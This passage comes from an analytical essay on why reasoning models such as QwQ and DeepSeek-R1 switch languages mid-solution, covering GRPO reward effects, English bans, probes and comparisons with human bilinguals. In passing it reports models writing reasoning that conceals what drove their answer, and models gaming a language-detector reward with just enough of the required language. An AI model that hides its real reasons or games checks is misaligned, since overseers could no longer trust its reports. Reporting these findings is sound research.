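As expected, switching in the Qwen models falls after fine-tuning and RLHF, then rises far above its original level in QwQ. Its longer answers can't explain the rise, because QwQ switched about nine times as often per token as the Instruct model.

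The DeepSeek models fit less well. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning in between. These are the only two models in the table that differ by RLVR alone, and the share of answers with a switch fell from 32.2% in V3-Base to 10.9% in R1-Zero. Li and colleagues discount V3-Base because it rambled and often failed to stop, which leaves them without a clean comparison. QwQ probably had extra fine-tuning as well as RLVR, and that fine-tuning could be the source of some of its stock English phrases.

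R1-Zero's low figure also conflicts with DeepSeek's report that the model mixed Chinese and English. The developers added a language reward for R1 to reduce this mixing. Greedy decoding may explain the low figure, as Li and colleagues suspect. Guo and colleagues found that greedy decoding made long reasoning more repetitive and gave unstable results, so they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 in their tests.

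How switching is measured may also matter. In answers with any switching, R1-Zero averaged about two switches and R1 about 16. But R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in the other language, more than twice R1's 0.38%. R1-Zero seems to have switched rarely and then stayed in English for a while, whereas R1 more often inserted a word or two. Readers might well notice the long English passages more, even though they involve fewer switches.

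### How a reward for correct answers can spread English words

DeepSeek used a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and a program gives each one a reward r. The method then computes an advantage for each answer,

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a Chinese question. Eight contain some English, and six of those are correct. The other eight are only in Chinese, and four of those are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each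 correct answer an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The average advantage is +0.26 for the answers with English and −0.26 for the Chinese-only answers, so English becomes more likely.

This can happen even if the English didn't help. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. If a model tends to write *wait* in English before checking its work, and the check finds a mistake, the English word gets as much credit as the check.

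Li and colleagues looked for this process in checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Theirs came from *Tina* (2025), a study that trained small reasoning models cheaply with GRPO. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and they tested it on MATH500 problems in English:

| Training steps | Answers that mix languages | Average score of mixed answers | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
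| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Up to step 800, mixed answers scored higher and mostly became more common, as the account predicts. By step 1,200 they no longer scored higher, yet at step 1,800 every answer was mixed.

All these figures are consistent with a sample of only 64 answers per checkpoint, of which nine were in one language at step 1,200, so the reversal may be chance. But samples this small also weaken the evidence for the earlier lead. Li and colleagues also report each score relative to a group average. Their numbers match the average over all 64 answers, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem. Mixed answers could therefore score higher in the pooled figures just because the model mixed more on easy problems.

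It is also odd that this model mixed languages on English problems, since the two larger distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never did. The paper's printed examples of mixing all come from QwQ, so they don't show what the small model's mixing looked like.

A rise in both language mixing and scores during one training run does not show that the two are connected. In most of the runs in *Tina*, the trends in answer length and in the reward for correct formatting shifted at some point without a matching change in accuracy.

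### Chinese words in English puzzles

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Logic-RL* that reinforcement learning can increase mixing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, all in English. Over the first 1,800 steps, Chinese words appeared in its reasoning and became steadily more frequent. The starting model had already been fine-tuned, so reinforcement learning was the only thing that changed.

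But answers containing Chinese words generally earned lower rewards, and Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing hinders reasoning. Li and colleagues inferred the opposite from their checkpoints.

Neither correlation shows whether the foreign words affected the answers. The puzzles varied in difficulty, with three to seven characters each, so Chinese may have appeared mainly on the harder ones, where rewards were lower anyway. A word can also correlate with reward without affecting the answer. In the same analysis, answers with the word *re-evaluate* scored much higher than average and answers with *reevaluate* scored lower, although a hyphen doesn't improve reasoning.

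Still, it is harder to argue that Chinese words spread because they helped if they were associated with lower rewards as they spread. Xie and colleagues speculate that some Chinese tokens may put the model into a useful internal state, and suggest testing whether even random token changes would do the same.

### Moving to a better-trained language

The connection between switching and reward is clearer when a model starts in a language it knows poorly. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian, with a reward for correct answers only. The share of Ukrainian in the model's reasoning dropped to almost nothing while its accuracy rose sharply.

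The study attributes this to occasional English traces, which training reinforces because they succeed more often. When the researchers lowered the temperature or used a stricter top-p setting, such traces became rare and the model stayed in the prompt's language, but accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points lower. These settings also reduce the variety of solutions in any language, so the lack of English traces may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

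The Llama model learned to change its working language, not to drop English words into a Ukrainian solution. Wang, Lange and colleagues separated the two by controlling the script in which reasoning models wrote. Forcing the models to reason in Latin letters or Chinese characters notably improved their accuracy. A model restricted to Latin letters can't alternate between Hindi and English in their usual scripts, so the benefit must come from using a language in which it has had more training. (It could still alternate between English and French.)

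Mixing two languages within a text may itself help, however. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, a 2026 study, researchers trained models on specialised tasks whose text combined English with another language. These models did better in the other language than models trained on English tasks, on tasks in that language, or on some of each. The last group also saw both languages, so combining them within a text seems to have helped. It may help a model connect what it learned in English with questions in another language. But the researchers mixed the languages in the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model benefits from switching on its own partway through a solution.

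### Forbidding English

To test whether QwQ's switches help, Li and colleagues banned English from its answers to Chinese prompts. At every step, they removed all English tokens from the candidates, and the model continued with the best remaining one. Its score on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points, a drop that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

The ban turned about 54 correct answers into wrong ones and about 26 wrong answers into correct ones, for a net loss of 28 problems. The counts of 54 and 26 are estimates derived from the p-value, assuming an ordinary two-sided test.

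The ban improved accuracy on the 118 questions from China's college entrance examination. Li and colleagues think QwQ reasons better in Chinese about such questions, but still switches into English because of a tendency that usually helps.

The scores without any ban support this explanation:

| Problems | Original language | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | English | 90.6% | 92.6% |
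| AIME 2024 | English | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Chinese entrance examination | Chinese | 87.7% | 84.3% |

QwQ did best in the language in which people had written the problems. On MATH500, its highest score came from English prompts, to which it replied almost entirely in English. Switching brought the Chinese score close to the English one but not above it, as we would expect if English words gave the model partial access to a stronger language. If alternation itself helped, we might expect the mixed answers to beat the English ones. (The AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap amounts to five of them.)

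The ban is also a rough test of how well QwQ reasons in Chinese. Suppose the model gives an English word a probability of 97% and spreads the remaining 3% over Chinese tokens. Removing the English word forces the model to write a token to which it gave a very low probability. The next token has to follow from that one, and if English is still more probable, the program has to intervene again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these interventions may therefore account for some of the 5.6 points.

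They compare the ban to asking a bilingual person to speak one language. But the Hong Kong students who gave up English for a day knew the rule in advance and could rephrase a sentence before they reached the difficult word. QwQ had no warning, because the program intervened only when the model was about to produce the English word.

A control experiment could measure how much the interference itself lowers accuracy. At the same number of points in each solution, researchers would block QwQ's most probable Chinese token and make it use the next most probable Chinese token. The blocked tokens should be about as probable as the English ones were. If accuracy again fell by five or six points, the loss of English would not be the reason. Accuracy rose on the entrance examination despite the interference, which suggests that interference isn't always very harmful.

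### A small network that decides when to switch

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the model's choice of switches. They collected points where QwQ switched naturally and others where its language entropy suggested it could have. At each point they generated the rest of the solution with and without the switch. They called a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the correct answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral otherwise.

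Of nearly 12,000 points in MATH500 solutions compared with and without a language switch, about 80% were neutral, 10.5% beneficial and 9.2% harmful. These proportions are close to what chance would produce. If language made no difference and every attempt at a problem had a 90% chance of success, only the version with the switch would be correct in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of comparisons, and only the version without it in another 9%. This estimate is rough because real problems vary in difficulty, but it suggests that many of the "beneficial" switches were just places where any change would have led to a different solution.

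The researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal vectors, to predict which kind of switch was coming. While QwQ solved new problems, the probe blocked natural switches it classified as harmful and made the model switch where it classified a switch as beneficial. Accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 on the entrance examination (standard deviation 2.12), averaged over five random splits of the problems into training and test sets.

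The test sets were small. Each entrance-examination test used a fifth of the questions, about 24, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. On the AIME, the probe trained on entrance-examination questions gained 3.33 points, which is one problem out of 30.

The probe's scores also give reason to doubt that it had learned to recognise useful switches. Li and colleagues added a point for each harmful switch it blocked or beneficial one it forced, subtracted a point for each beneficial switch it blocked or harmful one it forced, and averaged over all decisions. On the entrance examination the average was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040, so its good and bad decisions cancelled out. A probe trained on MATH500 scored slightly below zero on the examination questions and still appeared to raise accuracy by 2.12 points.

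In the probe's favour, two-thirds of its interventions on the examination questions promoted English, so it was not just keeping the model in Chinese, which would have helped there anyway. But Li and colleagues did not compare it with a program that blocks and forces switches at random, as often as the probe does. Their explanations of individual successes are no substitute for that comparison. In one solution, the probe changed the Chinese word for "elegant" into English, and they suggest that calling one's own method elegant sounds immodest in Chinese. That may be true, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the model found the right angle.

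### Rewarding a model for keeping to one language

Training a model to stay in one language avoids the sudden interference of a ban. In training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward,

R = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

A correct solution with a little language mixing still earns far more than a wrong one written in a single language. If a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution that is 90% Chinese earns 1.9 in total (1 + 0.9), and a wrong one entirely in Chinese earns 1.0.

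When all the answers in a group are correct, though, only the language reward separates them, and GRPO magnifies small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 correct answers are entirely in Chinese and the other is 90% Chinese. The mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. On easy problems, a few English words can therefore count against a solution as heavily as a mistake.

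Li and colleagues cite the drop in performance under this reward as a sign that mixing helps, but the drop was small. Guo and colleagues tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose language consistency declined steadily without the reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Since Li and colleagues studied mathematics, the result offers little support for their view of QwQ. The effect was larger for the Llama model in *Cross-lingual Collapse*. A language-consistency reward kept it reasoning in Ukrainian, but its accuracy improved noticeably less than without the reward. We would expect this if the reward reduces performance most when it keeps a model in a language it handles poorly.

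A cruder reward can fail to stop the mixing. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) discusses M-Thinker, which uses a language detector to give each response a single pass or fail. It also uses a stronger model to judge how well the reasoning matches a version in another language. Models trained with M-Thinker often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the required language to pass the detector's check.

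### Switching because nothing penalises it

Mixing could also spread in training without being useful, because the reward doesn't depend on it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) makes a similar argument about language drift, their term for reasoning text moving away from ordinary human language.

Their argument starts from the probability that a model answers a question x correctly. If z is a reasoning trace and y the correct answer, that probability is

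P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z),

where the sum covers all possible traces. RLVR increases the total, and it makes no difference whether the traces that contribute to it are in Chinese, English or gibberish. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under RLVR therefore has no upper limit, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the example traces set one.

Training often weakly limits how far a model can change. DeepSeek's version of GRPO, for example, included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But the developers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed gradual changes but didn't prevent them.

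Sullivan and Koller stress that permitting drift is different from causing it. They propose that drift arises when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems, and tested this by training three small models on school mathematics. Other models then read part of each trace and tried to guess the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve hardly any of the problems at first, traces from RLVR were harder to follow than traces from supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen, which could already solve many of them, there was almost no difference. Because the study trained only three models, something else about Qwen could explain the exception.

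The paper also proves that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. This does little to explain why rules against using English lower accuracy, because the paper's measure of drift includes the final answers as well as the reasoning. A model gets the highest possible reward by putting all its probability on the most likely answer, and this alone makes its drift from human language infinite, even if its reasoning stays in perfect Chinese. Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt whether language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

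Their account could explain why Chinese words spread through the English puzzle solutions even though they were associated with lower rewards, and why DeepSeek could discourage mixing with little loss of performance. It explains the Ukrainian case poorly, because the change of language there coincided with a jump in accuracy.

When the researchers repeated RLVR on the Llama and Gemma models with different random seeds, the models drifted in different directions, as shown by the trouble that models from one run had in following traces from another. Training one bilingual model repeatedly could help show whether language mixing spreads by chance or because it earns more reward. If it spreads by chance, some runs should produce a lot of mixing and others very little, whereas if it earns more reward, it should increase in nearly every run.

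### Whether switching is a strategy

Li and colleagues call language mixing a "strategic reasoning behavior" and, more cautiously, a "potentially deliberate" strategy. The ban on English is some evidence that QwQ's switches help on some problems, subject to the doubt about interference. If RLVR made those switches more common because they led to correct answers, one could call them a strategy in the way biologists talk about a plant's strategy for spreading its seeds, without implying deliberation.

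A deliberate strategy would require the model to switch where switching is likely to help and refrain where it isn't, but QwQ kept switching into English on the entrance-examination questions, where it did better without switching. In Lin and Jurgens's training experiments, randomly placed English did no worse than English placed by a stronger model, which gives no sign that the choice of place matters. They also found that fine-tuning can change how a model switches even when the training tasks contain no examples of switching, so how much a model switches can depend on training unrelated to when switching is useful.

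Reinforcement learning can establish a habit that helps on most problems and hurts on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models began training with two ways of solving problems, writing Python code and reasoning in prose. Prose worked better on the AIME and MATH500 problem sets, and code worked better on Minerva. RLVR moved the models almost entirely to prose, and their performance on Minerva fell. QwQ's use of English looks like a similar habit, useful on problems that resemble those where English helped during training.

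## What would make the resemblance an explanation

When Li and colleagues write that QwQ's switches mirror human behaviour, they could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it means for *undefined* in QwQ's Chinese solution |
|---|---|
| Same pattern | Bilingual people also put single English terms into Chinese sentences |
| Same function | The English word does for QwQ what it would do for a person, such as making the solution more precise |
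| Common origin | Bilingual people wrote sentences like this one, and QwQ learned the pattern from them |
| Same mechanism | QwQ reaches the English word by the same steps as a person, such as competition between two active languages |

A model could switch languages where people do, and have learned the pattern from them, without switching for the same reasons. Similarly, a parrot that learned from its owner to say "hello" whenever the front door opens may not be greeting anyone. Human triggers can explain why QwQ wrote *undefined* only if something that makes people switch, such as a word that is slow to come to mind, has a counterpart that makes QwQ switch.

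### What a switch is for and how it comes about

In his 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery. A shop till and a clerk with a pencil both add up prices, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the other two because the till adds in binary on a chip and the clerk adds in decimal on paper.

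Language switching in people and reasoning models would match at the computational level if it had the same function, and at the algorithmic level if it had the same mechanism. The functions already differ somewhat, because a speaker has to get a meaning across to someone without too much effort, whereas a model is trained to predict the next token or reach a correct answer. A clear term might serve both purposes, but we would need evidence that the switches help the model. For QwQ, most of that evidence comes from a ban on English, which may itself have disrupted the solutions.

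Researchers have made more progress on mechanism, at least in models. Nie and colleagues scored neurons in Llama3-8B by how much each raised the probability of the first token in the wrong language. The most important neurons were mostly in the last layers. They then switched off the 100 neurons whose importance had fallen most in a multilingually trained version of the model. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%, averaged over 14 languages, while scores on two other language tasks fell by only 1.5 and 0.2 points.

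This explains part of Llama3's switching without referring to people. To show that bilingual speakers switch by the same mechanism, researchers would have to identify a shared process, and suppression is one candidate. In Green's model, a speaker who has just suppressed a strong language needs extra time to return to it. If QwQ suppressed English in a similar way, English should stay unusually improbable for a few tokens after a point where QwQ nearly switched to English but continued in Chinese. Nobody appears to have looked for this effect.

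### Judging models too generously or too harshly

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in comparing models with people. One is anthropomorphism, reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily. Li and colleagues risk this when they suggest that QwQ switches languages to "clear its mind".

The other is anthropocentric bias, as described in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024). It can mean overlooking an incidental obstacle that keeps a model from showing what it can do, or dismissing a model's way of doing something merely because people do it differently. On this view, we shouldn't conclude that QwQ's switches serve no purpose just because a calculation of token probabilities produced them.

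Critics can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the term "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Shafique and Marchisio contrast intentional switching in people with unintended switching in models, but a biochemist who says *enzyme* in a Chinese sentence may not intend the switch or even notice it.

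Reading a model's reasoning trace may not solve these problems, because the trace can omit what determined the answer even when the model appears to be writing down its thinking. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and wrote reasoning that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. So when QwQ writes "maybe I made a mistake" in English, we can't assume that doubt caused the change of language. Even an accurate report of doubt wouldn't explain why the model expressed it in English.

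### The argument from resemblance

The case for treating the resemblance as an explanation has three premises:

1. Models switch language where bilingual people do.
2. In people, the places where they switch reveal why they switch.
3. Similar effects suggest similar causes.

If all three hold, models probably switch for reasons like people's.

The first premise is true of only some switches. Chinese speakers write *Cauchy* in Chinese sentences, but hardly anyone answers an Arabic question mostly in Chinese. Researchers may also have found human patterns because they were looking for them. Lin and Jurgens point out that searching for behaviours known from people can miss those that only models have, so they also derived categories from the traces.

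Some broader evidence does support the premise. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, collected up to 1,000 naturally mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and made a slightly altered version of each sentence. Bilingual people consistently preferred the natural sentences. Larger language models gave the natural sentence the higher probability more consistently than smaller ones did. Models have therefore learned a good deal about where people switch. But a model that recognises natural switches may not produce them, and could still put Chinese into a Thai answer.

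The second premise has a problem even when applied only to people, because different causes can lead them to switch in the same place. *Development of intrasentential code-switching patterns in Spanish-speaking English learners* lists cognitive control, patterns in the two languages, proficiency and social factors as widely accepted explanations. A speaker who switches at an unpredictable word, for example, could be struggling or could be warning the listener.

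In a second study, *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) gave a program only syntactic information. The program distinguished natural mixed-language sentences from altered ones as well as bilingual people did, and what it learned carried over to language pairs it wasn't trained on. If grammar alone predicts where a switch occurs this well, the location may be weak evidence of missing words or mental load.

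One can reply that grammar determines where a switch fits but not why the speaker switched. Calvillo and colleagues found an effect of surprisal even after matching sentences for grammar. De Bruin and colleagues had timed each word beforehand, so they didn't have to infer the cause of a switch from its place. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form. The place of a switch narrows down the possible causes, but identifying the cause takes other measurements, which are mostly missing for models.

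The third premise is the weakest when one system has learned by imitating the other. A recording of a cough sounds like a cough, but nobody concludes that the loudspeaker has a cold. Bayes' rule shows how much a resemblance should count:

new odds = old odds × P(resemblance | same mechanism) / P(resemblance | imitation).

Developers train language models to predict human text, so we should expect a good deal of resemblance whether a model switches languages by the same mechanism as bilingual people or only imitates text. Suppose human-like switches have a 90% chance of appearing if the mechanism is the same and an 80% chance if the model only imitates text. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing such switches, raise the probability of the same mechanism from 50% to 53%.

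A model that imitates bilingual writers could also share the mechanism behind their switches. The best way to predict where they switch might be to represent what makes them switch, including which words are hard to find. The resemblance can't confirm this, because a model that had memorised common mixtures would also produce human-like switches in ordinary text. Researchers need situations in which the two kinds of model would behave differently.

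### Inheriting the pattern from text

On the inheritance account, human triggers explain the training text, and the text explains the model. A Chinese engineer writes *API* out of habit, the sentence ends up on the web, and a model learns that *API* is likely in such sentences. In terms of probability,

P(model switches | training text, writers' reasons) = P(model switches | training text).

Once we know the text, we learn nothing more about the model from the writers' reasons. If every author had written *Cauchy* in Latin letters only because a publisher's style guide required it, the text would be the same and so would the model.

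This account explains the direction of QwQ's switches well. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted documents that mix Chinese and English in two large collections of educational web pages. About half the documents in the Chinese collection mixed the two languages, compared with 0.4% in the English collection. Models show a similar imbalance before any reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' tests, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B sometimes mixed languages when answering Chinese prompts but never when answering English ones.

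The one-half figure overstates how much Chinese writers switch, because it includes company names such as *Microsoft* and some meaningless fragments. These collections also aren't QwQ's training data. But they suggest that a model can learn to put English into Chinese text, and seldom Chinese into English text, just by imitating its training text.

Inheritance explains longer switches less well. Only about 3% of the mixed passages in the Chinese collection were whole sentences in English, but QwQ sometimes wrote *perhaps* after a Chinese "or" and continued in English.

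But some of the text that models learn from was written by other models. Wang, Lange and colleagues compared Llama3.3-70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Average mixing entropy on the logic puzzles was 0.07 for the original and 0.23 for the R1-trained version. They couldn't examine the languages of that training text, so they can't say whether the model copied R1's mixing or learned to rely on English and Chinese. If it copied R1, the mixing came directly from another model, and any human trigger is at least one step further back.

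Lin and Jurgens suggest in their workshop paper that, with further testing, models might stand in for people in studies of multilingual thinking. If the resemblance is inherited, a model could be a useful guide to where bilingual writers switch, but experiments on it wouldn't show why they switch.

### Choosing from two sets of words

A different account holds that people and models share a rule for choosing words, which would explain the resemblance without any copying. Any system that can draw on two languages but produce only one word at a time will sometimes pick a word from the other language because that word is more available at that moment.

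Linguists have proposed something similar for people. *Language choice in bimodal bilingual development* argues that bilinguals build sentences the same way monolinguals do, but have "additional materials" to choose from. It considers people who know a spoken and a signed language, who can say one word while signing another. Linguists call this code-blending. Someone with two spoken languages has to choose between them because they can only say one word at a time.

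Tsoukala, Broersma and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating Code-switching Using a Neural Network Model of Bilingual Sentence Production*, showed that a neural network can switch languages without being trained on any mixed sentences. They trained small networks to express simple messages in English or Spanish, using about 200 words, and a signal indicated which language to use. During testing, they turned on the signal for one language before the first word and the signals for both languages after it. The networks trained equally on both languages switched in roughly a fifth to a quarter of their correct sentences, producing sentences such as "a happy cat tiene una pelota" ("has a ball").

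Some of the results resembled human behaviour. After equal exposure to the two languages together, networks that had learned both from the start switched in 21% of correct sentences, while those that had learned one language first switched in 1 to 2%. Balanced bilinguals also switch more than people with one dominant language. The networks had no human switches to copy, so similar behaviour in a larger model needn't come from copying either.

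But insertions of a single noun made up under 1% of the networks' switches, against more than 30% of comparable switches in two collections of human speech. Switching rates also varied widely. Among the 40 networks trained on both languages from the start, the rate for English sentences ranged from 2.3% to 80.8%, although the networks differed only in starting weights, training sentences and similar settings. A shared rule for choosing words can produce some switching, but apparently not the whole human pattern.

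The networks also differ from a language model because each one received the meaning of the sentence separately from the words. When Tsoukala and colleagues removed the meaning input and left only next-word prediction, the network still wrote grammatical sentences but never switched languages. An older speech-recognition study, *Training a code-switching language model with monolingual data* (2019), suggests that the network lacked overlap between the output vectors of the two languages. The study's ordinary model, trained on separate English and Mandarin text, failed to switch in the printed examples, but a version trained to make those vectors overlap did switch.

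A large language model may develop such an overlap by itself. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on English plus German, French or Spanish, with and without documents containing two languages. They checked whether a sentence's closest match inside the model was its translation. In a middle layer, it was for 93.7% of sentences when training included the bilingual documents and 92.5% when it didn't.

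For Chinese and English the answer may be different. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese. Models whose training included mixed text matched English and Chinese sentences correctly 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for models trained without it. So even if availability determines which language QwQ uses, it may have needed mixed text to link the two languages. Mixed text could then be necessary for switching even if QwQ doesn't copy the switches in it.

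### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Inheritance and shared selection both compete with the idea that human triggers, such as slow retrieval or mental load, have working counterparts inside the model. Four experiments could help to tell the three apart:

| Change | Human triggers act in the model | Inheritance | Shared selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove mixed text from pretraining | Switching continues where a word is hard to produce | Switching almost disappears | Switching continues if the two languages still overlap inside the model |
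| Add words that both languages share | More switching near them | More switching only near words of a kind that had switches near them in the training text | More switching even near newly invented words |
| Make problems harder but keep the same terms | More switching throughout | More switching only in stock phrases that go with difficulty | No change unless Chinese words become less available |
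| Describe a reader who knows only Chinese | Less English | Less English if writers in the training text adapted to such readers | No change unless the description makes English less available |

**Removing mixed text** from the training data is the most direct test of inheritance, and Shao and colleagues came closest to running it. They asked their models to translate English into German. After training on normal web text, 86.6% of the translations were in German. After training without any bilingual documents, only 43.6% were, and most of the rest were in English. Restoring the documents that mix languages raised the figure only to 45.2%, while restoring translated documents raised it to 89.7%.

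Removing mixed text therefore led to more output in the wrong language, the opposite of what inheritance predicts for switching. But the models were failing to translate an English sentence they had been given, which is very different from inserting *undefined* into a Chinese solution. Wang, Li and colleagues also removed mixed documents from a collection of English and Chinese text. The model became worse at Chinese, but they didn't measure how often it switched.

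Rooryck and colleagues have released models that would suit a first test. A language model produced their mixed-language training text by translating words and sentences, so the switch points were not chosen by a bilingual writer who was tired or missing a word. Researchers could have these models continue Chinese stories and count the English words. If the models switched where the training text had switched, they would have learned a pattern that no human trigger directly caused. One set of models was trained on text with random foreign words instead of sensible translations, so testing it would show whether exposure to mixing is enough to produce switching.

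Full-scale removal is difficult because filters miss the switches that matter most here. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) discarded about 48 million mixed sentences from its Indonesian data by removing those with a mixing index above 5. In its usual form, the index is the percentage of words outside the sentence's main language, so a twenty-word sentence with one English word scores exactly 5 and stays in.

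An experiment with **shared words** would test whether Clyne's triggering hypothesis extends to models. *Shared Lexical Items as Triggers of Code Switching* (2023) counts names such as *Twitter* as shared, and also treats words such as *taxi*, which many Arabic speakers use, as possible triggers. For QwQ, researchers could write two versions of a Chinese problem about an invented theorem, with the theorem's name in Latin letters in one and in Chinese characters in the other. They would then count the English in each solution, leaving out the name.

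More English after the Latin name wouldn't settle the matter, since QwQ's training data includes plenty of other foreign names in Chinese text. The researchers would also need a model with public training data to check how often English follows such names there. If the model inherited the switching from that data, the effect should be strongest for the kinds of names that English most often follows. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) provides lists of words that English shares with Spanish, French and German, but it studies how models understand these words, not whether they trigger switches.

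**Harder problems with the same terms** would separate mental load from vocabulary. The knights-and-knaves puzzles nearly do this, but those with more characters probably also need longer solutions. A better version would keep six characters and change only how their statements fit together. If Zoey says "Oliver is a knight and I am a knave", she must be lying, so both are knaves. A puzzle made of such statements is very easy, but another with the same names and nearly the same words could force the solver to try one case after another.

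Comparing only the openings of the solutions would again limit the effect of length. If load affects QwQ as it may affect people, English should become more common throughout the text. If QwQ has only learned that solvers write "maybe" or "wait" in English when they are stuck, English should become more common only in such phrases and the text that follows them.

**Changing the reader** is the weakest of the four tests, because all three accounts can fit a model that adapts to its reader. Even Tsoukala and colleagues' networks have a signal for which languages the setting allows. The closest attempt is *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026), which examines whether models use earlier conversation to judge how well a user knows Korean and adapt their answers to that level. In its example, the user mixes Korean and English, and a suitable answer gives the explanation in the user's better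 language but keeps the Korean word *imo* ("auntie").

That study concerns answers, which are written for a reader, but QwQ's reasoning comes before its answer and isn't addressed to anyone. The test with the pupil in Gansu and the engineer in California should therefore count the English in the reasoning and the answer separately. If the amount of English changed only in the answer, QwQ would be adapting its answer to the reader, and the English in its reasoning would need another explanation.
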